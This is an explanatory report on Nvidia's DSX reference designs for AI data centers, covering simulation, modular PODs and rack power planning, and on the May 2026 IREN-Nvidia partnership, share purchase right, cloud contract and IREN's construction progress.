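| Question before construction | Program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Where will the hall get too hot? | Cadence's simulation tools | Temperatures and airflow |
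| What happens when electrical equipment fails? | ETAP | Load on the remaining equipment, settings for protective devices |
| Will the network and its software work together? | DSX Air | Errors in the network plan or configuration |
| Does the layout work? | Omniverse | A shared 3D model to review |
| How should the controls respond to changes? | Partners' control software, such as Phaidra's | Control programs tested on the twin |

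DSX Air simulates the processors and switches but not the building. Nvidia says that setting up an AI factory in simulation cuts deployment time "from months to days". The cloud company CoreWeave uses DSX Air to rehearse operations before its hardware arrives. Nvidia reports that this shortened CoreWeave's testing but doesn't say by how much.

### Testing a power failure in advance

Nvidia's *User Interface Walkthrough* shows how a planner can test a hall's power panels, the cabinets that distribute electricity to the racks. The planner switches off one or more panels, raises the load and sees which remaining panels overload.

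As an invented example, suppose four panels of 1 MW each share a group of racks that draws 3 MW at full power.

| Failed panels | Load on each remaining panel at full power | Highest safe load for the racks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 MW | 100% |
| 1 | 1 MW | 100% |
| 2 | 1.5 MW | 67% |
| 3 | 3 MW | 33% |

This group can lose one panel without slowing down, but a second failure at full power would overload the other two. The planner could add a fifth panel, so that three remain after two failures. Capping the racks at 67% of full power whenever two panels are out would be cheaper, but the software would have to act before the breakers trip. The planner could also accept the risk, since two panels rarely fail together.

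A spreadsheet is enough for an example this small. Simulation is more useful when hundreds of panels carry uneven loads, or when a change to the wiring also affects the cooling.

The *Overview* of Nvidia's public blueprint describes the blueprint as an example for developers that needs customization before production use. Its efficiency and cost figures are demonstration values that don't change when the user runs a simulation. If its figure of about 0.0003 kilowatt-hours per token were accurate, a GB300 rack would produce only about 150 tokens a second, or two per GPU. The blueprint models a 50-acre site with GB200 and GB300 racks as sample computers, although Nvidia calls it fully compatible with the Vera Rubin design.

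### How accurate are the predictions?

A full airflow simulation can take a couple of hours or more on ordinary processors, according to Cadence's *Physics Underpinning Decisions* (2026). Cadence, which makes simulation software, says GPUs can run it up to 32 times faster, which could cut two hours to about four minutes. Engineers also train a neural network on the results of many simulations. Cadence says this surrogate model can make a prediction in less than 10 seconds, so a planner can try hundreds of layouts and run the full simulation only for the best ones.

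A surrogate model copies any errors in the simulations used to train it. Nvidia's *Thermal and airflow surrogate model for Datacenter design* describes one that Nvidia developed with the manufacturer Wistron. It predicts temperature, air speed and pressure in a hot aisle from the aisle's size and number of racks. Its training data came from simulations at maximum load after conditions had settled, so it can't predict how quickly a hall heats up when cooling fails. Nvidia doesn't compare the model's predictions with measurements from a real hall.

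No such comparison seems to be public for a whole DSX site either. Cadence and Microsoft have worked on digital twins for data center cooling, and their future tasks include validating changing airflow by experiment, according to Design & Reuse, an electronics industry website. Air matters less in a Vera Rubin hall, where liquid removes almost all the heat from the GPU racks, but simulations of pumps, pipes and chillers also need to be checked against measurements.

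In *Nvidia's vision*, an analysis for Uptime Institute, Talib (2026) called DSX "an early-stage architectural concept" and described its demonstrations as pilots. She wrote this in January, before Nvidia released the Vera Rubin design, but her warning about keeping a digital twin accurate still applies. If staff replace a pump or move racks without updating the model, its predictions gradually become less reliable, so operators would have to maintain the twin for as long as they use it.

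### Dividing a gigawatt into blocks

Four buildings like Nvidia's 250 MW example would use about a gigawatt. Their 16 halls would contain 384 Scalable Units, which are repeated blocks of 16 GPU racks. Each unit has a power budget of 2.5 MW, including cooling.

Nvidia groups the units, which each have their own power and cooling, into larger deployment units. The 34.5 kV supply to each part of the building runs in a loop that is normally open at one end. If a section fails, operators can isolate it and supply power from the other end. The network grows in fixed steps, so the owner can open some halls while crews build others.

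Repetition saves time because engineers can design and simulate a block once, then adjust it for each site. Buyers can also order hundreds of identical pumps and panels before they settle the details of every building, and keep one stock of spare parts. Commissioning crews can reuse the same test procedure and should get faster with practice. Talib also thinks standard modules could shorten commissioning, but says grid connections, permits, land and cooling resources will still limit how fast large sites can open.

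### What is in a DSX POD?

Builders can move some of this repeated work to a factory. When Nvidia launched the DSX blueprint in 2025, it named Bechtel and Vertiv as suppliers of factory-built modules. Vertiv is also developing a prefabricated data center called OneCore Rubin DSX.

A DSX POD is a container with the computers already installed. DIGITIMES's *Foxconn extends AI strategy to data center system integration* (2026) lists its contents as computing racks, network equipment, power distribution and liquid cooling. Nvidia's Vera Rubin POD has a similar name but is a set of racks that work together.

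*Nvidia DSX POD leads modular wave* (Tu, 2026) explains that the design moves installation, cabling, piping and system testing from the site to the factory. Meanwhile, workers at the site prepare the foundations, power and outside network connections. The factory tests the complete container before shipping it, and the site crew then connects it and brings it into operation. The racks, pipes and cables have to survive the journey, and Nvidia (2026) says its engineering work covers structural loads as well as power and cooling.

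According to *Nvidia DSX POD targets AI factories* (Chang, 2026), Microsoft and Amazon already had modular data centers. Nvidia acknowledges that the idea isn't new but says its design deals with the extra difficulty of dense, liquid-cooled AI racks. Containers are optional in DSX, and Nvidia still supports ordinary construction.

Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer, will be the first to make DSX PODs, at a plant in Houston, Texas. Nvidia says crews can deploy them at prepared sites "in as little as 14 days". *英伟达携手富士康在休斯敦生产模块化AI计算单元，预计2027年初交付* (2026), from the Chinese business news outlet 第一财经 (Yicai), reports that the 14 days begin when the equipment arrives and that the first containers are due in early 2027. No customer has yet tested the 14-day figure, so it is an estimate, as EconoTimes' *Foxconn Puts Factory Integration at Center of AI Infrastructure Push* (2026) also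 describes it.

### What the 14 days leave out

| Step | Part of the 14 days? | Reason or likely delay |
|---|---|---|
| Land and permits | No | The site must be ready first |
| Grid connection | No | Large transformers alone took about two and a half years to arrive in mid-2025 |
| Foundations, site wiring and outside network | No | Crews do this while the factory builds the containers |
| Outdoor cooling plant | No | The heat still has to leave the site |
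| Making, testing and shipping the containers | No | The count starts on arrival |
| Connecting the containers and starting them up | Yes | As little as 14 days, by Nvidia's estimate |
| Customer acceptance | Unclear | Nvidia doesn't define "deployment" |

Even if crews could install each container in 14 days, building all the containers for a large order could take much longer. At Nvidia's planning figure of 227 kW per rack, 200 MW would supply about 880 Vera Rubin racks. If each container held ten racks, the owner would need 88 containers, and a factory that finished one a day would take almost three months to make them.

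The gain also depends on how fast the alternative is. *The Race for the Warm Shell*, an investor newsletter by ambitioncapital, reports that Elon Musk's company xAI built a data center in 122 days and went from installing racks to training a model in 19 days. Those 19 days are only five more than Nvidia's estimate. xAI was exceptionally fast, so containers might help a less experienced builder more.

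Independent evidence on the time saved is limited. The manufacturer Flex, which is unrelated to the DSX Flex software, claims that its modular designs cut deployment time by up to 30%, according to BriefGlance's *Flex Partners with NVIDIA to Expedite AI Factory Deployments with Modular Designs*. Flex sells these designs, and a fair test would compare similar sites built with and without them.

Even if construction takes 30% less time, a site can't open until it has power. Suppose construction takes 24 months and the grid connection takes 30. Cutting construction to 17 months would let the owner start building later, but the site would still open in month 30. If the site already had power, it would open seven months sooner. Prefabrication is therefore most useful at sites like IREN's Sweetwater 1, where the substation was live before the first halls were ready.

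### When new chips date the building

Planning and constructing a building can take as long as Nvidia takes to release a new generation of chips. Nvidia makes each DSX reference design for one generation, so a building's design may be out of date soon after the building opens.

The expected move to Kyber racks shows the problem. A Scalable Unit with a 2.5 MW budget can power 16 Vera Rubin racks at about 156 kW each, including cooling, but only three Kyber racks at the expected 660 kW. Much of the floor would be empty, but the owner could still use most of the power, which is usually scarcer than space. Changing the equipment around the racks would be a bigger problem. Each Kyber rack would need nearly three times as much coolant as a 227 kW Vera Rubin rack, as well as an 800 VDC supply and perhaps a stronger floor.

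Nvidia's design keeps the power budget of each block fixed and lets its contents change. Nvidia says the blocks "can evolve across campus phases and GPU generations", and the building's regular structural grid leaves room to change the layout. Nvidia also says its standard rack design is partly meant to be ready for future architectures. An owner can postpone some choices by fitting out one hall at a time. The approach is sensible, but Vera Rubin is the first generation with a full DSX reference design, so refitting a DSX hall for later chips is still untested.

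Containers might make replacement easier, because an owner could swap an old one for a new one. The new container would have to fit the same connections, and the site would need enough power and cooling for it.

Local conditions also limit how much of a design builders can reuse. Siemens bases its Vera Rubin design on UL standards, which are common in North America, so a builder elsewhere may need different electrical equipment. A cooling plant sized for Ireland's climate would be too small for West Texas. Nvidia leaves regional engineering of the DSX POD to its partners, so each new region adds design work and approvals.

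Standardization can also spread a mistake. If a hose in the standard block is too weak, a gigawatt site could have the same fault in all 384 units. Factory tests can find a badly fitted hose, but they may miss a design flaw that takes months to cause a leak. Similarly, if a manufacturer's digital model overstates a pump's flow by 5%, every site designed with it could have too little cooling. Owners can reduce these risks by running the first block at full load for some time before ordering the rest, although this loses some of the time that repetition was supposed to save.

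## What did IREN and Nvidia agree in May 2026?

IREN and Nvidia announced three arrangements on 7 May 2026. The first was a partnership for up to 5 gigawatts of DSX-aligned infrastructure at IREN's sites. IREN also gave Nvidia the right to buy up to 30 million IREN shares, and Nvidia signed a contract to rent $3.4 billion worth of computing from IREN over five years. Only the rental contract clearly requires Nvidia to pay IREN anything, although some news reports treated the partnership as a firm commitment.

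| Arrangement | Size | What the companies have to do |
|---|---|---|
| Partnership | Up to 5 GW | Collaborate, with no minimum amount or deadline |
| Share purchase right | Up to 30 million shares at $70 each | IREN has to sell if Nvidia asks and the conditions are met, but Nvidia can decline |
| Cloud contract | $3.4 billion, using 60 MW | IREN supplies working GPUs and Nvidia pays for them |

### "Intend to support", "up to" and "over time"

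In their joint announcement, Nvidia and IREN wrote that they "intend to support deployment of up to 5 gigawatts" across IREN's data center pipeline "over time" (Nvidia, 2026). The sentence states an intention, which is weaker than an obligation, and sets no deadline. It also doesn't specify who would pay for the sites or who would build them. The 5 gigawatts is a maximum with no minimum, so a single 200 MW building would be consistent with the sentence.

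The companies wrote that future deployments "are expected to focus" on Sweetwater, IREN's 2-gigawatt campus in Texas, and that they expect it to become a flagship for DSX. Sweetwater has only 40% of the 5 gigawatts, so most of the total would have to go elsewhere. The firmest wording in the announcement is that the companies "will collaborate" on installing Nvidia's computers in DSX AI factories for startups, AI companies and other businesses, though it would be hard to show that either had failed to do so.

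The announcement includes no construction schedule, no GPU order and no penalty if the sites never open. It names no customers for the new capacity. It doesn't require IREN to buy only Nvidia hardware. It also doesn't require Nvidia to reserve chips for IREN, which could matter in a shortage.

IREN's next large purchase, an order on 19 May for about $1.6 billion of computers from Dell, included firm commitments that the 5-gigawatt announcement lacks. In its filing with the SEC, the American stock market regulator, IREN gave the price, the campus where it would install the machines and the payment terms. It has to pay for each batch within 30 days of shipment, and the parent company guaranteed its subsidiary's payments unconditionally.

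Both companies attached legal warnings to the announcement. In its warning, IREN calls its forward-looking statements "neither promises nor guarantees". Listed companies routinely add such warnings, even to plans they are certain to carry out, so the wording of the announcement itself is better evidence of how firm the plan is.

IREN described the partnership more loosely in its quarterly results the same day. IREN (2026) called it a "5GW strategic partnership", without "up to", and wrote of "NVIDIA-aligned" infrastructure instead of "DSX-aligned", though almost any data hall full of Nvidia GPUs could be called Nvidia-aligned. On the results call, however, co-chief executive Daniel Roberts said "up to five gigawatts" of "DSX-aligned" infrastructure, according to the transcript IREN gave the SEC.

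Some other transcripts of the call get the name DSX wrong. In MarketBeat's *IREN Q3 2026 Earnings Report* (2026), Roberts seems to promise "HGX-aligned" infrastructure and an "MGX" reference architecture. Nvidia's HGX is a board of GPUs that other companies build into servers, and its MGX is a modular design for servers and racks, so the error turns a statement about whole data centers into one about the machines inside them. IREN's own transcript has DSX in both places, and so does the joint announcement.

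### How the press described the deal

Stocktwits' *IREN Stock Soars On Nvidia's $2.1B AI Investment Deal* reported that the partnership "commits IREN to delivering up to 5 GW", but the announcement contains no such commitment. The headline of Newsquawk's *Nvidia (NVDA) and IREN (IREN) partner for up to 5GW* said Nvidia was "to invest up to USD 2.1bln". This is closer to the announcement because it keeps "up to", but it still suggests that Nvidia had decided to invest. Roberts encouraged that reading by referring to "the $2.1 billion NVIDIA investment" on the call.

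IREN's shares rose 21% in after-hours trading, then lost some of the gain, according to Stocktwits. The rise is poor evidence of how much investors valued the plan for up to 5 gigawatts, because IREN also released its results and announced the $3.4 billion contract that day.

In MarketBeat's transcript, an analyst from the investment bank Needham asked how IREN would finance the new Nvidia deal, which the analyst put at around 5 gigawatts. Chief financial officer Anthony Lewis answered about the rental contract instead, saying that converting the halls at Childress would cost fairly little. Roberts then addressed the 5-gigawatt deal, saying that construction would take years, so IREN wouldn't need all the money at the start. Roberts added that the companies were discussing "other support mechanisms" from Nvidia in case IREN needed them.

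### The right to buy 30 million shares

Nvidia's right works like a stock option. For five years Nvidia may buy up to 30 million new IREN shares at $70 each, whatever they cost on the market:

30,000,000 × $70 = $2.1 billion

Nvidia would normally use the right only when the market price is above $70, because otherwise it could buy the same shares more cheaply from other investors. IREN's shares closed at $45.66 on 1 May, six days before the announcement, according to IREN's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026) of 4 August. Reaching $70 would have required a 53% rise from that price, and by August the shares were even lower.

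If IREN's share price reaches $100, Nvidia could pay $2.1 billion for shares worth $3 billion, a gain of $900 million. IREN could have raised more by selling the same shares to the public. If the price stays at $60, Nvidia has no reason to buy and IREN gets nothing. IREN therefore can't rely on the right to fund construction, because it would receive the cash only after its shares had done well, when it could most easily raise money from others.

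The $2.1 billion is also small compared with the plan for up to 5 gigawatts (5,000 MW). IREN is paying Dell $1.6 billion to equip 60 MW, so $2.1 billion would equip about 80 MW at the same price.

If Nvidia bought all 30 million shares, it would own about 7.7% of IREN, making it a significant shareholder but leaving it far from controlling the company. That percentage is based on the 357 million shares IREN had at the end of April plus the 30 million new ones. IREN also lists other shares it has since issued or may have to issue, mostly to holders of its convertible notes, which are loans that lenders can exchange for shares. With all of those included, Nvidia's stake would be about 5%.

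The right is subject to conditions, including regulatory ones, though the announcement doesn't name a regulator. IREN says in a footnote to its results that it has a Securities Purchase Agreement with Nvidia, and that the agreement's terms allow adjustments to the number of shares.

More importantly, Roberts said on the call that Nvidia's rights vest, or become usable, only as IREN deploys Nvidia GPUs at its campuses. They vest fully at 600,000 GPUs. This condition isn't in the joint announcement, and the August prospectus lists the 30 million shares and the $70 price without it.

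Roberts didn't say whether the rights vest in proportion to the number of GPUs. If they do, each GPU would let Nvidia buy 50 shares for $3,500, and the 150,000 GPUs that IREN plans to have by the end of 2026 would let it buy 7.5 million shares for $525 million. But the rights could instead vest in a few large steps, and the GPUs that IREN had installed or ordered before May might not count.

When Nvidia's rights vest also depends on what "deployed" means, because GPUs can reach a site months before technicians finish commissioning them. Roberts used "deployed" in the prepared remarks, but told the Needham analyst that Nvidia could invest "as we commission GPUs". Both words suggest that delivery alone wouldn't count, but the binding terms are in the Securities Purchase Agreement. If it counts delivered GPUs, Nvidia's rights could vest before IREN has shown that the machines work.

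Roberts argued that vesting makes Nvidia "a partner who wins as we deliver". This is partly true, because Nvidia can't exercise its full right to invest if IREN builds very little. But Nvidia doesn't have to invest even if IREN installs every GPU, and it doesn't have to compensate IREN if the plan fails.

The condition, as Roberts described it, also does not depend on DSX. An air-cooled Blackwell GPU in a former bitcoin hall would count as much as a Vera Rubin GPU in a building that follows Nvidia's facilities design. Nvidia benefits from the right when IREN installs more Nvidia chips and IREN's share price rises.

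### How much power do 600,000 GPUs need?

IREN's plan for 2026 allows a first estimate. It has 150,000 GPUs on 480 MW of gross power:

480 MW ÷ 150,000 = 3.2 kW per GPU

600,000 × 3.2 kW = 1.92 GW

Nvidia's rights would therefore vest fully at about 1.9 gigawatts, which is 38% of the 5 gigawatts and close to the capacity of the Sweetwater campus alone.

The 3.2 kW per GPU is an average across air-cooled and liquid-cooled halls. IREN expects to put about 74,000 GPUs in 180 MW of converted air-cooled space, or 2.4 kW each. That leaves 76,000 for the 300 MW of liquid-cooled Horizon buildings, or 3.9 kW each. The 3.9 kW figure is consistent with IREN's earlier estimate of more than 19,000 GB300s per Horizon building.

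Vera Rubin GPUs use more power. Nvidia plans for up to 227 kW in a rack of 72, and the ratio of gross power to IT load at Childress is 1.5:

227 kW ÷ 72 × 1.5 ≈ 4.7 kW per GPU

600,000 × 4.7 kW ≈ 2.8 GW

This assumes that the owner reserves full power for every rack and that a new site needs as much overhead as Childress. It leaves out storage and network equipment outside the GPU racks, which would raise the total somewhat.

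MaxLPS would lower the power needed per GPU. Nvidia's example site in the 250 MW class holds 110,592 Vera Rubin GPUs and has a power budget of about 263 MW for computers, cooling and central equipment. That is only 2.4 kW per GPU, although the budget doesn't include all the reserve capacity a real site would need.

| Type of site | Power per GPU | Power for 600,000 | Share of 5 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
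| Air-cooled Blackwell halls | 2.4 kW | 1.5 GW | 29% |
| IREN's planned mix for 2026 | 3.2 kW | 1.9 GW | 38% |
| GB300 racks in Horizon buildings | 3.9 kW | 2.4 GW | 47% |
| Vera Rubin with MaxLPS, little reserve | 2.4 kW | 1.4 GW | 29% |
| Vera Rubin with full power reserved | 4.7 kW | 2.8 GW | 57% |

Under any of these assumptions, Nvidia could gain its full right to invest while IREN still had more than 2 gigawatts left to build. The 600,000 GPUs would use all 5 gigawatts only if each needed 8.3 kW of gross power, nearly 1.8 times the highest figure in the table. Later GPUs might come closer to that, but IREN will already have installed many that use less.

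The threshold is also much closer to IREN's published plans than 5 gigawatts is. IREN aims to have 1,210 MW of AI capacity in 2027, enough for about 378,000 GPUs at 3.2 kW each, or 63% of the number required. It would then have until about May 2031, when the five years end, to install the rest.

### The $3.4 billion cloud contract

The rental contract is smaller than the partnership but much more definite. Nvidia will rent air-cooled Blackwell GPUs at Childress for five years for internal use. IREN will install them in 60 MW of existing data centers and expects the service to start growing in early 2027. It is a managed service, so IREN will also run much of the software and support the users. Roberts said Mirantis, a cloud software company IREN was buying, would be central to this.

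Kent Draper, IREN's chief commercial officer, told analysts that the company hadn't disclosed the number of GPUs. At the 2.4 kW per GPU of IREN's other air-cooled halls, 60 MW would hold about 25,000. This allows a rough estimate of the price:

$3.4 billion ÷ 5 years = $680 million a year

$680 million ÷ 25,000 ≈ $27,000 per GPU a year, or about $3.10 an hour

The $1.6 billion order from Dell is for this contract. It comes to about $64,000 per GPU, including servers, storage, network equipment, installation services and warranties, and would take up a little under half of the contract's value. The other $1.8 billion has to cover five years of electricity and staff, the work on the halls and interest on any loans, and whatever remains is profit.

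Roberts called the contract "the first step" in the partnership, although the joint announcement doesn't mention the contract. It is good evidence that Nvidia trusts IREN to run computers for it, but weak evidence that IREN will build DSX sites, because the halls already exist and IREN built them for bitcoin mining. Draper said such halls are attractive because converting them costs less than building new liquid-cooled ones, but the DSX facilities design is for new buildings with liquid-cooled Vera Rubin racks.

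Even if the companies count these halls as DSX-aligned, the contract covers only 1.2% of the 5 gigawatts.

The contract also makes IREN's sales for 2026 look more complete than they were. IREN measures them in annualized run-rate revenue (ARR), its estimate of a year's revenue at current or contracted rates. In May it reported $3.1 billion of ARR under contract and a target of $3.7 billion for the end of the year. According to the notes to IREN's results, the two figures cover different things, so the $0.6 billion difference does not measure how much IREN had left to sell.

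| Source of ARR | Under contract in May | Target for end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | $1.9 billion | $1.9 billion |
| Nvidia | $0.7 billion | Not included |
| Other GPUs in British Columbia and at Childress | $0.5 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Total | $3.1 billion | $3.7 billion |

Excluding the Nvidia contract, which starts in 2027, IREN had sold $2.4 billion of its 2026 target, or about 65%. The remaining $1.3 billion depended on customers for roughly 50,000 GPUs due in the second half of the year. On the call, a Canaccord Genuity analyst put the gap at about half a billion dollars, and Roberts and Draper answered without correcting the figure. Later that month, when IREN announced the Dell order, it added the Nvidia contract to the target, raising it to $4.4 billion.

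### Which sites make up the 5 gigawatts?

The partnership's 5 gigawatts matches the secured power that IREN reported that day. IREN's figures for individual sites add up to most of that total.

| Site | Gross power | Stage in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Childress, Texas | 750 MW | Commissioning in the first Horizon building, with construction and hall conversions under way |
| Prince George, Mackenzie and Canal Flats, British Columbia | 160 MW | GPUs installed at Prince George only |
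| Sweetwater, Texas | 2,000 MW | One substation live and construction started on the first phase |
| Kiowa, Oklahoma | About 1,600 MW | Power due to increase from 2028 |
| Spain | 490 MW | Purchase not complete, design and permits in progress |
| Total | About 5,000 MW | |

The Childress figure is the sum of IREN's plans for 300 MW in the first four Horizon buildings, 50 MW in the first air-cooled conversions and 400 MW in the 2027 expansion. The Kiowa figure is the 5 gigawatts minus the capacity of the other sites. Childress, British Columbia and Sweetwater total 2,910 MW, the contracted grid power IREN reported in August 2025. Kiowa and Spain, the newer additions, make up about 42% of the 5 gigawatts.

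The Spanish sites still belonged to Nostrum Group, a Spanish developer, when IREN counted them. IREN's results that day listed the purchase as pending, and IREN issued shares for it on 12 June. Draper told analysts that Nostrum had secured the land and power, but that IREN still had to finish the design and permits before building.

It is less clear whether the total included Australia. Roberts said on the call that IREN had added sites in the Asia-Pacific region, but IREN's results described its Australian projects as still "advancing toward connection agreement". The other sites already add up to 5 gigawatts, so the May total probably included little or no Australian power. In August IREN included Australia, but the total was still "approximately 5GW". Either the Australian addition was too small to change the rounded total, or IREN had lowered its figure for another site.

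According to the August prospectus, IREN counts a site toward the 5 gigawatts if it has a signed grid connection agreement, a letter of agreement or an "equivalent". These could differ a good deal in how firmly they bind the grid company, and IREN doesn't say how many megawatts fall under each. If one of the listed sites fell through, IREN might be able to replace it, because it has other projects outside the 5 gigawatts, including several in Texas and more than a gigawatt under development in Spain.

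The partnership's maximum equals all of IREN's secured power, so it includes power that IREN has already assigned to other kinds of buildings. The first four Horizon buildings use 300 MW and hold GB300 racks for Microsoft. The air-cooled halls in British Columbia and at Childress, including those for Nvidia's own contract, use about another 460 MW. If "DSX-aligned" means a building that follows the Vera Rubin facilities design, only about 4.2 gigawatts remain. To reach 5 gigawatts, IREN would then have to find more power or rebuild halls that it is now filling with Blackwell GPUs. A looser definition could cover all of these buildings, but the 5 gigawatts would then include some that IREN had planned or finished before the partnership began.

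## How much has IREN built, and how closely does it follow DSX?

On 30 September 2026 IREN had 93 MW of IT load in operation, up from 41 MW three months earlier, according to *IREN(IREN.US)2027财年Q1电话会* (2026), an account of the company's 5 November results call by the Chinese financial news site 金融界. At the ratio of IT load to gross power that IREN plans for Childress, 5 gigawatts of gross power would support about 3.3 gigawatts of IT load, so IREN had about 2.8% of that running. Horizon 1, a single building, accounted for 50 MW of the roughly 52 MW added that quarter.

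### From Childress to Australia

The table shows how far IREN had taken each site by early November, or the latest earlier date for which it gave a stage.

| Site | Gross power | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Horizon 1, Childress | 75 MW | Microsoft accepted it in August 2026 |
| Horizon 2, Childress | 75 MW | GPUs in place, Dell commissioning them |
| Horizon 3, Childress | 75 MW | All three halls live, GPUs on site |
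| Horizon 4, Childress | 75 MW | GPUs due within weeks |
| Rest of Childress | 450 MW | Hall conversions and Horizons 5 and 6 under way |
| British Columbia | 160 MW | GPUs working at Prince George, more planned at Mackenzie |
| Sweetwater 1, Texas | 1,400 MW | Substation live, first phase under construction |
| Sweetwater 2, Texas | 600 MW | Secured power, with construction under way by IREN's account |
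| Kiowa, Oklahoma | About 1,600 MW | In development, power due to increase from 2028 |
| Spain | 490 MW | In development |
| Australia | 900 MW at Redbank, no figure for Bundey | In development |

At Childress, IREN is limited more by buildings, GPUs and the money to pay for them than by electricity, because the site already has its grid power. In August 2025 IREN was using 650 MW there, almost all of it for bitcoin mining. It aims to have mostly exited mining by the end of 2026, according to Quartr's *IREN Q1 2027 earnings summary* (2026), an automated digest of the company's results documents. IREN planned to have about 350 MW of gross AI capacity at Childress by then. Roughly 400 MW of connected power would therefore be mostly unused until IREN converts more halls and completes Horizons 5 and 6 in 2027.

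Few of the GPUs planned for the existing 80 MW of halls at Mackenzie, British Columbia, can have been working by the end of September, because IREN added little outside Horizon 1 that quarter. In November, co-chief executive Daniel Roberts said IREN had secured 100 MW at Mackenzie and had started leveling the ground for new liquid-cooled buildings. It isn't clear whether the 100 MW includes the existing 80 MW.

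The sites outside Texas and Canada are much further from running computers. IREN has completed its purchase of the Spanish developer Nostrum and says work is progressing at Badajoz in Spain, Bundey in Australia and Kiowa. When an analyst asked on the November call how IREN would rank Oklahoma and Spain if money stayed tight, Roberts described such sites as cheap options. IREN can hold the land for little, and spending rises as a site gets closer to operating.

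Redbank, the 900 MW Australian site, is the newest addition. Chief commercial officer Kent Draper said IREN announces projects only after signing a binding grid agreement, so Redbank presumably has one. If so, IREN's secured power should now be close to 6 gigawatts, because the other sites total about 5. In November, Roberts still put the total at "more than 5 gigawatts", which fits either figure. He said another 35 gigawatts were in development, but that not all of it would lead to grid agreements.

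### Horizons 1 to 4

The four Horizon buildings serve a $9.7 billion contract with Microsoft. In August 2025 IREN expected to deliver Horizon 1 by the end of that year. Microsoft accepted it, with its computers, in August 2026, about eight months after that date. The earlier date may have referred to the building alone, which had live power by the last quarter of 2025.

IREN prefers to compare its build time with the industry average. Roberts said the company took about 14 months from the first construction work to a finished cluster of GB300s. The property company JLL puts the industry average at 18 months for a 50 MW data center, not including GPU installation. On these figures IREN did more work in less time, which is impressive for its first large liquid-cooled building. But it had a head start because it already owned the land and had a working grid connection beside the site, and many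 of the builders in JLL's average may have had neither.

The later buildings should be a better test, since a company ought to get faster when it repeats a design. IREN had started site works for Horizon 2 by August 2025. If it delivers the building in January or February 2027, the work will have taken at least 17 or 18 months, about the same as JLL's average.

Some of that time is due to Microsoft asking IREN, after accepting Horizon 1, to reconfigure and upgrade part of the network so that the full 200 MW could serve the newest AI models. Roberts said on the November call that delivery would move to January and quite possibly to the end of February, depending on suppliers. He called the extra cost of new cables, labor and a different installation method trivial, and 金融界 reports that IREN faces no penalty for the change.

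Roberts attributed the delay mainly to the customer's request. Quartr's digest lists customer design changes, the timing of supplies, and delays by third parties. The two accounts are compatible, but the second makes it harder to attribute the whole delay to Microsoft's choices. Horizon 4 was still waiting for GPUs in November, less than two months before the original deadline, so it might have been late even without any change to the network.

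Microsoft seems to be paying for Horizon 1 in the meantime. Its contract is worth an average of $1.9 billion a year, or $475 million for each building. IREN announced Microsoft's acceptance on 13 August, 49 days before the quarter ended, counting the day itself:

$475 million × 49 ÷ 365 ≈ $64 million

IREN reported $65 million of "AI cloud leasing" revenue that quarter, a category that didn't appear in the previous quarter's results. The amount suggests that Microsoft began paying the full rate in mid-August. At that rate, each month of delay to the other three buildings postpones about $120 million of revenue. IREN may still collect the money later if the contract runs for its full length from the delayed start date.

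Microsoft was also reviewing data center projects linked to IREN, Nebius and Nscale, and dropping some it considered risky, according to EconoTimes' *IREN and Microsoft Revise Texas Data Center Schedule; Delays Possible* (2026). This news made investors more nervous about the delay. The article treats the review and the schedule change as separate matters, and Microsoft's request for a better network is also a sign that it intends to use these buildings. The review is a bigger concern for the sites IREN hasn't sold yet, because Microsoft was also weighing whether to sign new cloud agreements.

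### The targets in May, August and November

IREN's short-term targets slipped in November, while its target for the end of 2027 stayed the same.

| Target | May 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons 1 to 4 complete | By the end of 2026 | Last quarter of 2026 | January 2027, possibly the end of February |
| First AI expansion | 480 MW gross by the end of 2026 | About 0.3 GW of IT load by the end of 2026 | In its final stages, with some capacity due early in 2027 |
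| Second AI expansion | 1,210 MW gross in 2027 | About 0.8 GW of IT load in 2027 | 0.8 GW of IT load by the end of 2027 |
| ARR in operation | $3.7 billion by the end of 2026, without Nvidia's contract | $4 billion by the end of 2026 | Over $4 billion by the end of January 2027, possibly February |

A delay of one or two months matters little to a plan that will take years. The amount of work left is more important. To get from 93 MW to 0.8 gigawatts by the end of 2027, IREN has to bring about 707 MW into operation in 15 months:

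707 MW ÷ 15 months ≈ 47 MW a month

That is nearly one Horizon building a month, and IREN had delivered one by November. IREN is working on many buildings at once, so the pace is less extreme than it sounds. Horizons 2 to 4 will add 150 MW when Microsoft accepts them, and the rest of the first expansion needs roughly another 60 MW, mainly in converted halls.

The remaining 500 MW is the 2027 program, which IREN divided in May among Horizons 5 and 6, air-cooled halls at Childress, and the first phase of Sweetwater 1. The two Horizon buildings account for 100 MW of IT load and Sweetwater for 200 MW, which leaves about 200 MW for the air-cooled halls. IREN plans to use 250 MW of gross power for those halls. That would be about 1.25 MW of gross power per megawatt of IT load, compared with 1.5 MW for the Horizon buildings, so the converted halls would have less room for overhead and reserve.

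On the November call, a Goldman Sachs analyst asked how IREN could cut its spending plans without lowering the 2027 target. Roberts answered that the cut affected the pace of work on the 35 gigawatts of longer-term projects. If so, the cut would not threaten the 2027 target, but his answer doesn't show that the buildings are on time. Roberts gave no target for 2028.

If IREN reaches 0.8 gigawatts on time and then keeps adding 47 megawatts a month, the other 2.5 gigawatts of IT load would take about four and a half years, until the middle of 2032. IREN could go faster by building several large phases at Sweetwater at once, but it would have to speed up considerably to finish before Nvidia's right to buy shares expires in 2031.

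### Sweetwater 1

At Sweetwater, the planned flagship for DSX, IREN energized the first substation on schedule in spring 2026. It is now building the first phase, with 200 MW of IT load for Vera Rubin computers, and expects to bring it into use in 2027. More capacity should follow from 2028.

IREN's targets imply a gross capacity of 330 MW for the first phase at Sweetwater, though the company has not given a separate figure. The 2027 expansion takes IREN's total from 480 to 1,210 MW, and Childress supplies 400 MW of that increase. The remaining 330 MW is a little under a quarter of the first Sweetwater site's grid capacity.

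Sources disagree about Sweetwater 1's capacity. IREN's site plans gave 1,400 MW for Sweetwater 1 and 600 MW for Sweetwater 2, which add up to the 2,000 MW it reports for the campus. 金融界 gives 1,540 MW for Sweetwater 1 but keeps the total at 2,000 MW. If 1,540 MW is correct, IREN has moved 140 MW from the second site to the first. The higher figure could also be an error in the account of the call, or a rating of the substation's equipment, which designers often make larger than the load. The 1,400 MW figure is safer to use because it comes from IREN's own documents and fits the published total. The difference doesn't affect the 5 gigawatts.

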